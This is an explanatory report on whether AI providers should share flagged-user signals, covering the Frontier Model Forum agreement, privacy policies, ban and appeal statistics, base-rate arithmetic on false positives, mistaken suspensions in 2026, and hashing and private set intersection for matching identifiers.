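# Sharing flagged-user signals between AI providers and the risk of cascading false positives

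## What AI providers tell each other about users today

AI providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that run AI models and give users access to them. They forbid some uses, such as fraud or writing malicious software, and close accounts that appear to break the rules. A banned user can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor normally won't know about the ban. Providers could address this by telling each other which users they have flagged. Whether they should do so depends on how much abuse the warnings would stop and what would happen to users flagged by mistake.

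In a hypothetical case, a security researcher pastes part of a computer virus into a chatbot and asks how the code hides from antivirus programs, a routine question in that line of work. An automated detector classifies the conversation as malware development, and the provider closes the account. A week later, the researcher applies to a second provider with the same email address and payment card. The second provider has received a notice about that email address from the first, and it refuses the application without investigating further. The researcher has lost access to two services because of one error, and may not know that the two decisions are connected.

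A *flag* is a provider's record that an account appears to have broken its rules, whether or not a ban followed. A *flagged-user signal* is information about a flagged account that one provider (the originator) sends to another (the recipient). The recipient can use a signal against a particular person only if it includes an *identifier*, such as an email address, phone number, payment card or network address, that lets the recipient recognise the same user. An *exchange* is any standing arrangement through which providers send each other signals. The recipient can treat a signal as a *lead*, which is a reason to look at the account, or as an *automatic block*, which is sufficient reason to refuse the account. The second provider in the invented case treated the signal as an automatic block.

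A *false positive* is a flag on an innocent account. It becomes a *cascading false positive* when it leads other providers to act against the same person. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent accounts that a detector flags, the *base rate* is the share of all accounts that are abusive, and *precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, and the difference matters to a provider receiving signals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accounts are abusive, and a detector flags all 10 along with 10 of the 990 innocent ones. Its false positive rate is about 1%, but its precision is 50%, so a provider that took every signal as proof would be wrong half the time.

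### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Most of the public record on sharing between AI providers concerns the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. It said the aim was to manage risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

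The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data that a developer trains a model on).
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. The examples are potential threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attacker, such as a network address.
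- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with a biological weapon or an offensive cyberattack.

The threats category is the one that can involve information about individuals, since a potential threat actor is a person or group and an indicator may lead to someone's account. But the definition covers only threats to the models themselves. On a plain reading, it excludes a user who has a chatbot write scam emails, because that misuses the model without attacking it. A user who jailbreaks a model could well meet the definition, as could a researcher who tests jailbreaks for legitimate reasons. The Forum's published descriptions don't mention lists of ordinary banned users.

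The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the six firms that take part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety and security. One lets a member develop indicators of compromise and profile threat actors. Another lets a member improve its systems for detecting anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse. None of the nine mentions refusing or closing an account, but none rules it out. A member that loaded another firm's indicators into its own detection system would be acting within the published terms, and could flag a person based on the other firm's judgment.

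The Forum describes legal and technical arrangements that protect the companies by keeping exchanges confidential, guarding intellectual property and ensuring compliance with antitrust law. The published descriptions do not mention notifying a person whom a member has named as a potential threat actor, or how that person could contest the label. This omission is hardly surprising in an agreement about jailbreaks and weapons, but it would be a serious gap in an agreement about customers.

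By February 2026, Frontier Model Forum members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the shared material to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. It did not publish the number of items exchanged or describe a case in which a shared item exposed a particular abuser. Its later statement that the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements" is therefore only the Forum's own claim, and it does not help estimate what a shared list of users would achieve.

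The arrangement is likely to grow. The Frontier Model Forum plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier AI developers, and is exploring exchanges with governments, according to the May brief. Outside opinion also favours expansion. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas for work. The participants ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. That category covered threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons, so the ranking does not endorse pooling customer records.

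The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing schemes with vague mandates burden their members with "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decision. A bare notice that a competitor has banned a certain email address fits that description well.

### Distillation and Amazon's commitment

In April 2026 there were signs that the Forum's channel had begun to carry information about breaches of ordinary terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, described the three companies sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which is querying a rival's model at scale, against its terms, to train another model on the answers. The companies' stated worry was Chinese competitors.

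Distillation is closer to the problem of flagged users than jailbreaks are, because the evidence for it is in how accounts behave. A single question from a distiller can look innocent, but volume, repetition and coordination across accounts reveal the operation. One provider could warn another by describing the pattern of queries, which would not identify anyone. It could also share the email addresses, payment cards and network addresses behind the accounts, but then a mistake would affect whoever held them. The Forum's May brief, which came out a month after the Bloomberg report, does not include distillation among its examples, although a company could reasonably count it as unauthorised access.

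Amazon makes a related commitment in its Frontier Model Safety Framework. It says it will share "threat patterns and indicators", and responses and mitigations where appropriate, through industry bodies such as the Forum. The purpose is collective defence against adversaries who try to undermine the security of frontier models. As in the Forum's agreement, the target is people who attack a model, not customers who break an acceptable-use rule. But "indicators" is a broad term, and can include details that point to particular people, such as the IP address of one household.

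### What the privacy policies permit

Providers' privacy policies allow far more sharing than the Forum agreement covers. In a privacy policy, a company tells its users what it may do with their data. This does not show that the company does it, or that a given disclosure would be lawful.

OpenAI's policies come closest to naming competitors as recipients of user data. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, allows the company to share a person's data, including details of how they have used its products, with "industry peers", governments and other third parties, where the law permits. In ordinary usage, industry peers include other AI providers. The listed grounds include preventing fraud, protecting the safety of users or the public, and a determination by OpenAI, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms, its policies or the law. That last ground sets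 no minimum severity for the violation and doesn't require a human to check the finding. The policy would therefore allow OpenAI to tell a competitor about the researcher in the invented case. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, contains the same clause but also lists a right to object to processing that OpenAI bases on legitimate interests.

Under the US policy, OpenAI also receives information from "trusted security and safety partners" to prevent fraud, abuse and other threats to its services. It may keep data from a banned account after the user asks for deletion, to protect the service against further violations. This means a flag can remain on record after the account is deleted.

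Anthropic's revised terms took effect on 8 July 2026, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies. The version in force from 12 January allowed Anthropic to disclose personal data to service providers and business partners for purposes such as hosting, auditing and research. The July version allows Anthropic to both "receive and disclose" such data, and the purposes now include investigating safety and security issues and preventing fraud, abuse and violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models.

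The change is smaller than it may seem. The January text already allowed Anthropic to disclose data to third parties to protect against fraud or to enforce its contracts. The July text keeps that power but requires a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary, for example to prevent serious harm or to enforce its terms. The explicit provision for receiving abuse-related data from partners is new. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes this part of the revision as added clarity about when the company may share data with third parties. The disclosure clauses do not name industry peers, but "other third parties" is broad enough to include them.

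Google's privacy policy (2026), effective 2 April, rules out sharing personal information outside the company except in listed cases. One exception covers disclosures that Google believes in good faith are reasonably necessary to enforce its terms of service, including investigating potential violations. Another covers disclosures needed to deal with fraud, security or technical issues. Google also collects information from security partners to protect against abuse. The policy covers search, email and video as well as AI. For Google's chatbot, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) supplements the general policy and allows the company to keep some data for longer where fraud or abuse prevention requires it.

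These terms mostly affect people with personal accounts. OpenAI's policy excludes content the company processes for business customers, which falls under separate agreements, and Anthropic applied its July changes only to its Free, Pro and Max plans. If the researcher had used an employer's account, the employer's contract would have governed much of what the provider could share.

### Four kinds of shareable information

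"Threat information" is a loose term, and the harm that an error does to an innocent person depends heavily on which kind of information was shared. Four kinds are worth distinguishing. One is the content hash, a short code that a program computes from a file or an identifier. Two companies that hold the same file compute the same code, so they can discover the match without sending each other the file.

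| What a provider shares | Example | Public evidence of sharing between AI providers | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack techniques | The wording of a jailbreak | The Frontier Model Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks | Recipients refuse some harmless prompts, whoever writes them |
| Content hashes | The code for a known abuse image | Absent from the Forum's published examples | Recipients block a lawful file wherever it turns up |
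| Identifiers of organised groups | Network addresses behind a hacking campaign | Within the Forum's threats category, which includes potential threat actors and cyber-threat indicators | People who share an address or a tool with the group come under suspicion |
| Identifiers of individual users | The email address of one banned customer | Absent from the Forum's published descriptions; OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with industry peers | One person loses access to several services |

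Few people object to providers sharing attack techniques. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, its description names nobody, and a recipient can test it before acting on it. Sharing hashes is more contentious because platforms have to agree on which files belong on a list. Social platforms have argued about this for years over shared databases such as the one run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Still, an error in a hash list mislabels a file rather than a person.

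The controversy is over sharing the identifiers of individual users. A provider that receives a flagged identifier cannot easily check the flag, because the evidence is a conversation on another provider's servers and the user is not there to explain it. Supporters can answer that only an identifier will stop a determined abuser who has already moved to another service, since a warning about a technique will not. Both points are correct, and the disagreement is over whether sharing identifiers stops enough abusers to justify the number of innocent people refused service.

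The Forum's published terms seem to limit sharing to identifiers of organised groups. This looks like a safe middle course, but groups are hard to separate from individuals in practice, because a group consists of accounts and each account has a holder. Innocent people can match a group's identifiers. A university may route thousands of students through one network address, and a security researcher who studies a hacking group will handle the group's own files. A recipient that compares an indicator with its list of customers turns a fact about an address into suspicion of a person, and that suspicion can be no sounder than the original flag.

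## How an account gets flagged and how often the flag is wrong

The chance that a flag is wrong depends on how the provider checks what its software detects and on what the user appears to have done.

### From a prompt to a ban

Flagging usually starts with a *classifier*, a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as malware development or harmless conversation. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company makes its classifiers from its own Claude models, either by giving the model instructions or by training it further. Several classifiers can check one conversation, each for particular types of harm. A separate check compares the hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools, along with blocklists and reports from other users.

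Providers also look at an account's record over time. OpenAI's 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires online services to report on their content moderation, describes an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. A user who kept misusing a service could lose access to it or lose the whole account. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message may seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a long conversation or across several conversations.

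Some account-level evidence has nothing to do with what the user wrote. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that around 2 November 2026 OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. Such limits work against resellers who run accounts in bulk, but they could also affect a family that shares a computer. *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, argues that resellers can learn what a normal account looks like and imitate it, while a real customer who travels or pays from another country looks irregular. The post offers no data, but the reasoning holds for any signal that abusers can observe and control.

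It is less clear how often a person checks the software's findings before a ban. In an April 2026 post about violence, OpenAI wrote that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. On its general moderation page, updated in May, it wrote only that staff "may review" flagged content. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, but its published totals do not show how many of those bans a person checked. Reviewing each account for five minutes would take about 650 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, so software probably closes most accounts without anyone reading the conversations.

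OpenAI typically responds to a violation by warning the user or blocking the model's answer, and bans people for "egregious behavior" in a small set of cases, according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Further violations after a warning can lead to permanent closure of the account. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Sharing flags between providers would extend this practice to several companies.

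The last step is an appeal. OpenAI says that it "may" notify users of the reasons for its decision, and that it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. According to its 2024 report, a human agent reviewed appeals against account closures. The two 2026 pages describe reviews of appeals but don't mention a human reviewer.

### Which violations depend on intent

Some violations are easy to establish, such as uploading an image whose hash matches that of a known child abuse image, because the user's purpose hardly matters. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them, and 12,614 (84%) came from hash matches. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images missing from the databases of known images, which is harder because the software has to classify an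 unfamiliar picture. In 2024, OpenAI's practice was to temporarily remove a suspected abuse image of this kind and have a moderator look at it before reporting it.

Even a hash match identifies only the file, not the uploader, who may have stolen the account.

Clear-cut cases like these make up a tiny part of enforcement. Even if each of Anthropic's 15,079 reports had led to a separate ban, they would account for only about one ban in 750.

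In other categories, an abuser and an innocent person can type the same words. The invented researcher's question about a virus could also come from a criminal who is writing one. A biology student and a would-be attacker may both want to know what makes a pathogen spread easily, and a novelist may need a convincing murder plan. The difference between the innocent user and the abuser is often a fact outside the conversation, such as an employer's permission to test a network or the ownership of a device. A human reviewer can read more of the conversation than a classifier scored, but may still be unable to establish that fact.

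Anthropic's ban total also includes people who broke its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its services. Someone who connects from an unsupported country has not necessarily endangered anyone, but a second provider that learned only that Anthropic had banned their email address could not tell them from a fraudster.

### What Anthropic's ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes a page with the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from the January 2026 edition of that page, and those for the first half of 2026 come from the July edition. The percentages are calculated from the totals.

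| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, while the share that users appealed stayed at about 3.5%. The success rate of appeals rose from about 3% to about 11%.

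Neither 11% nor 0.4% is a sound estimate of the share of Anthropic's bans that were wrong. The first would mean that Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months, and the second includes only the bans it overturned.

The 11% covers only people who appealed. Many banned accounts probably belong to operators who create them in bulk and find it easier to open a new account than to appeal. Bans on those accounts are mostly correct and rarely appealed, so 11% is likely to overstate the share of all bans that were wrong. The 0.4% is likely to understate it, because it counts every ban that was not appealed as correct. An innocent person may miss the notice, expect nobody to read the appeal, or move to a competitor. Reviewers also reject some valid appeals.

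If every successful appeal corrects a real mistake, the number of wrongful bans follows from two unknown quantities:

wrongful bans = successful appeals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

Anthropic's published totals for the first half of 2026 are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans, depending on how many wrongly banned users appealed and how many of them won. If half appealed and all of them won, Anthropic made 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of all bans. If only one in 20 appealed and half of those won, it made 1.68 million, or 15%.

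The higher success rate of appeals doesn't prove that detection got worse, either. Anthropic's software may have made more mistakes as bans increased, but its reviewers may also have become more willing to reverse decisions, or a different mix of users may have appealed. Totals by type of violation would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic's page doesn't include them.

A provider could directly measure how often its bans are wrong by drawing a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, and having experienced staff review each case afresh. OpenAI reported in 2024 that human raters periodically checked its automated systems' output for accuracy, but the report did not include an error rate from those checks.

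### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and for child-safety reports, of which there were 126,597 in the first half of 2026, but no headline totals for bans, appeals or reversals.

OpenAI also files detailed data under the Digital Services Act, but its counting rules make the numbers hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI records warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total includes people who were warned but kept their accounts. It may also count several actions against one piece of content.

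The main figure in the 2024 report's section on accuracy is a 42% improvement by a new moderation model over the old one in an internal test. The test used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier finds violations without flagging harmless material. The figure does not measure how many users OpenAI banned by mistake.

The available figures for Google cover its other services, not Gemini. *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of large platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025, found that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome, or 39.1%. Google reported another 17.8 million complaints for Search without breaking down the results. Most complaints went to TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Google, whose moderation has little in common with closing a chatbot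 account, and the platforms define a complaint differently from one another. The 39.1% therefore can't be used to estimate how often Google wrongly bans Gemini users, but it does show that large companies reverse many of their decisions when users object.

Outside checks are also weak. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and online platforms out of court. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in most of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed for an independent review.

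### Why detectors for rare abuse mostly flag innocent people

Even without audit data, we can calculate how a good detector can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 belongs to someone who uses the model to build malware. Its detector catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 900 accounts and wrongly flag about 10,000.

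If 1,000 of a provider's 10 million users are abusers, and a detector flags 900 of them along with 0.1% of the innocent users, it flags 9,999 innocent people. Only 900 of the detector's 10,899 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

The result changes completely when abuse is more common, although the detector stays the same:

| Base rate | Abusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
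|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

The number of innocent people flagged barely moves, because almost everyone is innocent in all three cases. Only the number of abusers changes. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of abusers that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

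To reach 90% precision when only 1 account in 10,000 is abusive, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to one innocent user in 100,000. Even a low false positive rate affects many people on a large service. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. A 0.1% false positive rate across that many people would produce about 186,000 mistaken flags.

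A false-positive rate of 0.1% per account is hard to achieve because each conversation is another chance for a classifier to flag the user wrongly. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless conversations and its errors are independent, an innocent user who has 100 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of at least one false flag.

False flags probably aren't independent of one another. They tend to fall repeatedly on the same occupations, such as security researchers, who ask about malware every working day. A second provider with a similar classifier might well flag the same researcher without receiving any signal from the first.

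Human review greatly improves precision. If staff looked at all 10,899 flags in the first case, cleared 95% of the innocent users and confirmed 95% of the abusers, they would correctly confirm 855 abusers and wrongly confirm about 500 innocent users. Precision would rise from 8% to 63%, but more than a third of the confirmed flags would still be wrong. The 95% is also optimistic for violations that depend on intent, because the reviewer may lack the one fact that would clear the user.

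Most of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans may still have been correct. Bulk fake accounts may be common and easy to recognise, which would put them in the bottom row of the table, while a search for people building weapons or malware may belong in the top row. Most of a provider's malware flags could therefore be wrong even if nearly all its bans are right. A company that receives a signal needs to know the precision for that type of violation, because the provider's overall record is a poor guide to it.

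### Mistaken suspensions in 2026

The clearest admission of error came from OpenAI in June. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's status notices from 5 and 6 June. OpenAI began investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC on 5 June, and within two hours it reported that an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It declared a recovery at 16:09, but announced at 21:19 that it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after the start. In the notices, OpenAI confirmed the mistake and said it had restored access, but did not give the number of people affected or the cause.

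If OpenAI had been automatically sending its suspensions to other companies, those companies could have received wrong signals for hours before anyone could correct them. The correction at 16:09 would also have missed the users OpenAI had not yet identified.

A second set of errors involved reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to work out how it functions, often by turning its compiled software back into readable code. In October, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this easy with AI coding agents, and people used it to remove ads from their televisions or revive devices that the manufacturer had abandoned. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that some of them then lost access to the agents.

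The best-documented case concerns a security researcher known as log4j. On 23 October, the researcher reported that OpenAI had closed their account, which held about $500 of credit, for "cyber abuse". The researcher said the work involved only their own Samsung television. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" access, according to an email that the researcher published. The Chinese outlet 新智元 described the email in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The email did not mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong.

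Before that, on 26 October, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni had written publicly that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding agent, and that a fix was coming. Gogineni thus acknowledged that the problem went beyond one account, but this does not establish that any other particular ban was wrong. The evidence for the other cases is the users' own reports. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) includes a user who said on 12 October that OpenAI had banned a four-year-old account after an attempt to use the tool, and a developer who reported a warning on 2 November after having Codex review the security of the developer's own code. OpenAI has not said how many accounts were affected.

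The log4j case closely resembles the invented researcher's, except that it took place in public and no second provider is known to have received the flag. A person without an audience might have waited longer for a correction or never received one.

Anthropic's users also ran into restrictions, but the reported consequences were milder. When a classifier marks a request to one of the newer models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a cybersecurity matter, the agent reruns it on an older model, Opus 4.8, and stays on that model until the user switches back, as Cornelißen (2026) explained in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*. Some users also reported outright refusals. A mistaken flag of this kind leads to a weaker answer or an interrupted task, but the user keeps the account, which is much better than losing it over a request whose purpose is unclear.

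The largest group of complaints in November is the hardest to assess. From 7 November, ChatGPT users, including subscribers paying $200 a month, reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. By the next day, OpenAI had not explained the closures or said how many there were, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). OpenAI's support staff directed one user to the normal appeal process but gave no reason for the ban. Another user said OpenAI had rejected a first appeal within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute.

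Many of these bans may have been correct. 机器之心 found that, according to users, the closures fell most heavily on people who had resold access, shared accounts or bought subscriptions through cheaper countries, although some who denied doing any of this also lost their accounts. Google has faced similar complaints after reportedly banning hundreds of paying subscribers who had used a third-party tool called OpenClaw, citing malicious use that had degraded its service, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). Neither set of reports establishes how many innocent people lost access.

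In the November wave, a ChatGPT subscriber said that OpenAI had closed their account because it was linked to another account the company had already banned. The subscriber denied ever having a second account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. If the subscriber is right, OpenAI attributed one person's violation to someone else even though it relied only on its own records.

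## What a shared signal contains and how it is matched to a person

The subscriber who denied having a second account was disputing a link OpenAI had made between two of its own records. A provider that receives a signal from a competitor has only a few fields of data for deciding whether the flagged person is one of its customers and how seriously to take the flag.

### The fields of a signal

No AI provider appears to have published a format for flagged-user signals. The nearest working model is ThreatExchange, a Meta service through which companies share warnings about threats such as malicious web addresses. Meta's *ThreatDescriptor* page defines each entry as a "subjective opinion" submitted by one member. Several members can submit opinions on the same web address, and Meta lists each one separately under its owner's name. An exchange of flagged users would need roughly the same fields.

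| Field | ThreatExchange's version | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The web address, hash or other item, and its type | The recipient has nothing to match |
| Reason code | Tags and a short description | The recipient can't tell malware from a breach of regional limits |
| Severity | A rating of how dangerous the threat is | Minor and grave violations look alike |
| Confidence | A score from 0 to 100 | The recipient has to guess how often the originator is wrong |
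| Evidence | A link to a public page with more context, and a note of how the member vetted the entry | The recipient can't check the flag |
| Date | When the opinion became valid and when it stopped | The recipient can't tell whether a phone number has changed hands since |
| Originator | The member that submitted the entry | The recipient has nobody to ask |
| Expiry | When the owner no longer considers the item a threat | Old flags stay in use |

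The confidence score is less informative than it looks. Meta's *Submit New Data* page defines it as how likely the entry's status is to be accurate, and the member that files the entry chooses the number. A score of 90 is meaningful only if about nine in ten of that member's 90-rated entries turn out to be right, and no field records how often they do. Nor does any field show whether the affected person was notified, appealed or won the appeal. That information would matter a great deal for entries about customers, though it hardly matters for web addresses.

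Copies of a shared signal can also go out of date. A ThreatExchange member can later change who may pass an entry on, but according to Meta's *ThreatExchange Resharing Controls*, the service doesn't push the change to members who have already accessed the data. If an exchange of flagged users handled corrections that way, a recipient would keep acting on a withdrawn flag until it checked the entry again.

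### What the proposed distillation indicators can identify

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, makes the most specific proposal for sharing between AI companies. *Adversarial Distillation* recommends that US firms exchange four kinds of signal about distillation campaigns: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts, but not the text of the prompts.

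Current practice seems to fall well short of this proposal. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. However, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI labs and cloud providers, though it did not list them.

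Account indicators identify people most directly. CNAS lists API keys (codes that software sends with each request to identify the customer to bill), email addresses, credit cards and billing addresses among the identity data that providers can see. These data work best for identifying honest customers, who tend to have one email address and one or two cards, because the people running distillation campaigns buy credentials in bulk. Anthropic traced three campaigns to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and found that when it banned one account, another replaced it.

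Network origins identify a connection by details such as the address a request came from and whether that address belongs to a home or a company. Distillers often buy access through "transfer stations", which resell unauthorised access to US models and send the traffic through cloud servers and home connections. According to CNAS, the same infrastructure carries legitimate business traffic, and the resellers replace blocked addresses faster than anyone can update a blocklist.

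Behavioural patterns, such as request volume or near-identical prompts across many accounts, do not identify anyone but can still mislead. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as distillation. One reseller network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

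Hashed prompts would let two providers discover that they received the same text. CNAS notes that a transfer station can hide who sent a prompt but not the prompt itself. However, changing one character of a prompt produces a completely different hash, and Anthropic describes *variations* of a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. A comparison that ignores small differences would catch the variations, but it would also catch more ordinary users. Anthropic's sample prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which many people must ask for every day.

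Together, these indicators can identify individuals even if each seems anonymous. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts in the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers at DeepSeek. CNAS says that legal protection for sharing should not extend to personal data about legitimate users. But the originator decides who is legitimate before it sends anything, so the exclusion would not help a user it had flagged by mistake.

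### Matching, step by step

Suppose the first provider in the invented case sends the second one the researcher's phone number. The second provider would normally go through four steps:

1. It *normalises* the number, which means rewriting it in a standard form, such as digits only with the country code in front.
2. It hashes the result.
3. It compares the code with the codes of its own customers' numbers.
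4. It decides what to do about a match.

Normalising matters because "123-456-7890" and "1234567890" produce different hashes. But too much normalising creates false matches. Gmail ignores full stops in an address, but some other mail services don't. A rule that strips them from every address will correctly match two spellings of one Gmail account, but may wrongly match two different people's addresses on another service.

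The third step establishes only that two identifiers are equal, not that they belong to the same person. A match on a weak identifier is poor evidence of that, as the US credit bureau TransUnion showed when it compared people with a government watch list by name alone. A provider could require two matching identifiers, such as a phone number and a card, before acting, but it would then miss some abusers who change one of them.

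The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has warned since 2012 that hashing gives little privacy protection, though companies sometimes present it as a safeguard. A hash can't easily be reversed, but anyone who receives a hashed phone number can hash every possible number and look for a match. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues narrowed the world's possible mobile numbers to about 118 billion and hashed them all in under 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, hashing the roughly 500 million possible US mobile numbers would take less than a second.

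Mixing a secret key into the hash keeps outsiders from running this search, but every member of the exchange that computes its own codes needs the key and could therefore run the search too.

Email addresses are harder to list exhaustively than phone numbers, but the recipient doesn't need an exhaustive list. In its case against the counselling service BetterHelp, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had sent Facebook hashed email addresses of people who sought therapy, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. An AI provider also has its customers' addresses, so hashing can't hide a flagged person from a recipient who has them as a customer. The exchange exists to make that match. At best, hashing protects people the recipient has no record of, and it barely does that for phone numbers.

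### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection* is a better method from cryptography, in which two parties compare lists and learn only which entries they have in common. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a version in which one party learns the common entries and the other learns only the length of the first party's list.

For example, suppose the originator has flagged Ben and Dana, and the recipient has two new applicants, Ana and Ben. Both companies use the same hash function, which turns Ana's phone number into 2 and Ben's into 3. In all their arithmetic, they keep only the remainder after division by 23, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 becomes 4.

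The originator chooses a secret power, here 3, raises the number of each person it has flagged to that power, and sends the results without names. Ben's result is 4 and Dana's is 18. The recipient needs the same calculation for its applicants, but it doesn't know the secret power and doesn't want to reveal who the applicants are. So it first disguises each applicant's number by raising it to a random power of its own.

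| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient starts with the hashed number | 2 | 3 |
| The recipient disguises it and sends the result | 2⁹ → 6 | 3⁵ → 13 |
| The originator applies its secret power and sends the result back | 6³ → 9 | 13³ → 12 |
| The recipient removes the disguise | 9⁵ → 8 | 12⁹ → 4 |

The recipient ends up with 8 for Ana and 4 for Ben. Only 4 is on the originator's list, so Ben is flagged and Ana is not. The recipient can't work out whom 18 stands for without the secret power, and the originator has seen only 6 and 13, from which it can learn nothing about the applicants. (The fifth and ninth powers undo each other because 5 × 9 = 45 and the powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, so the 45th power is the same as the first.) Real systems use enormous numbers so that nobody can find the secret power by trial and error.

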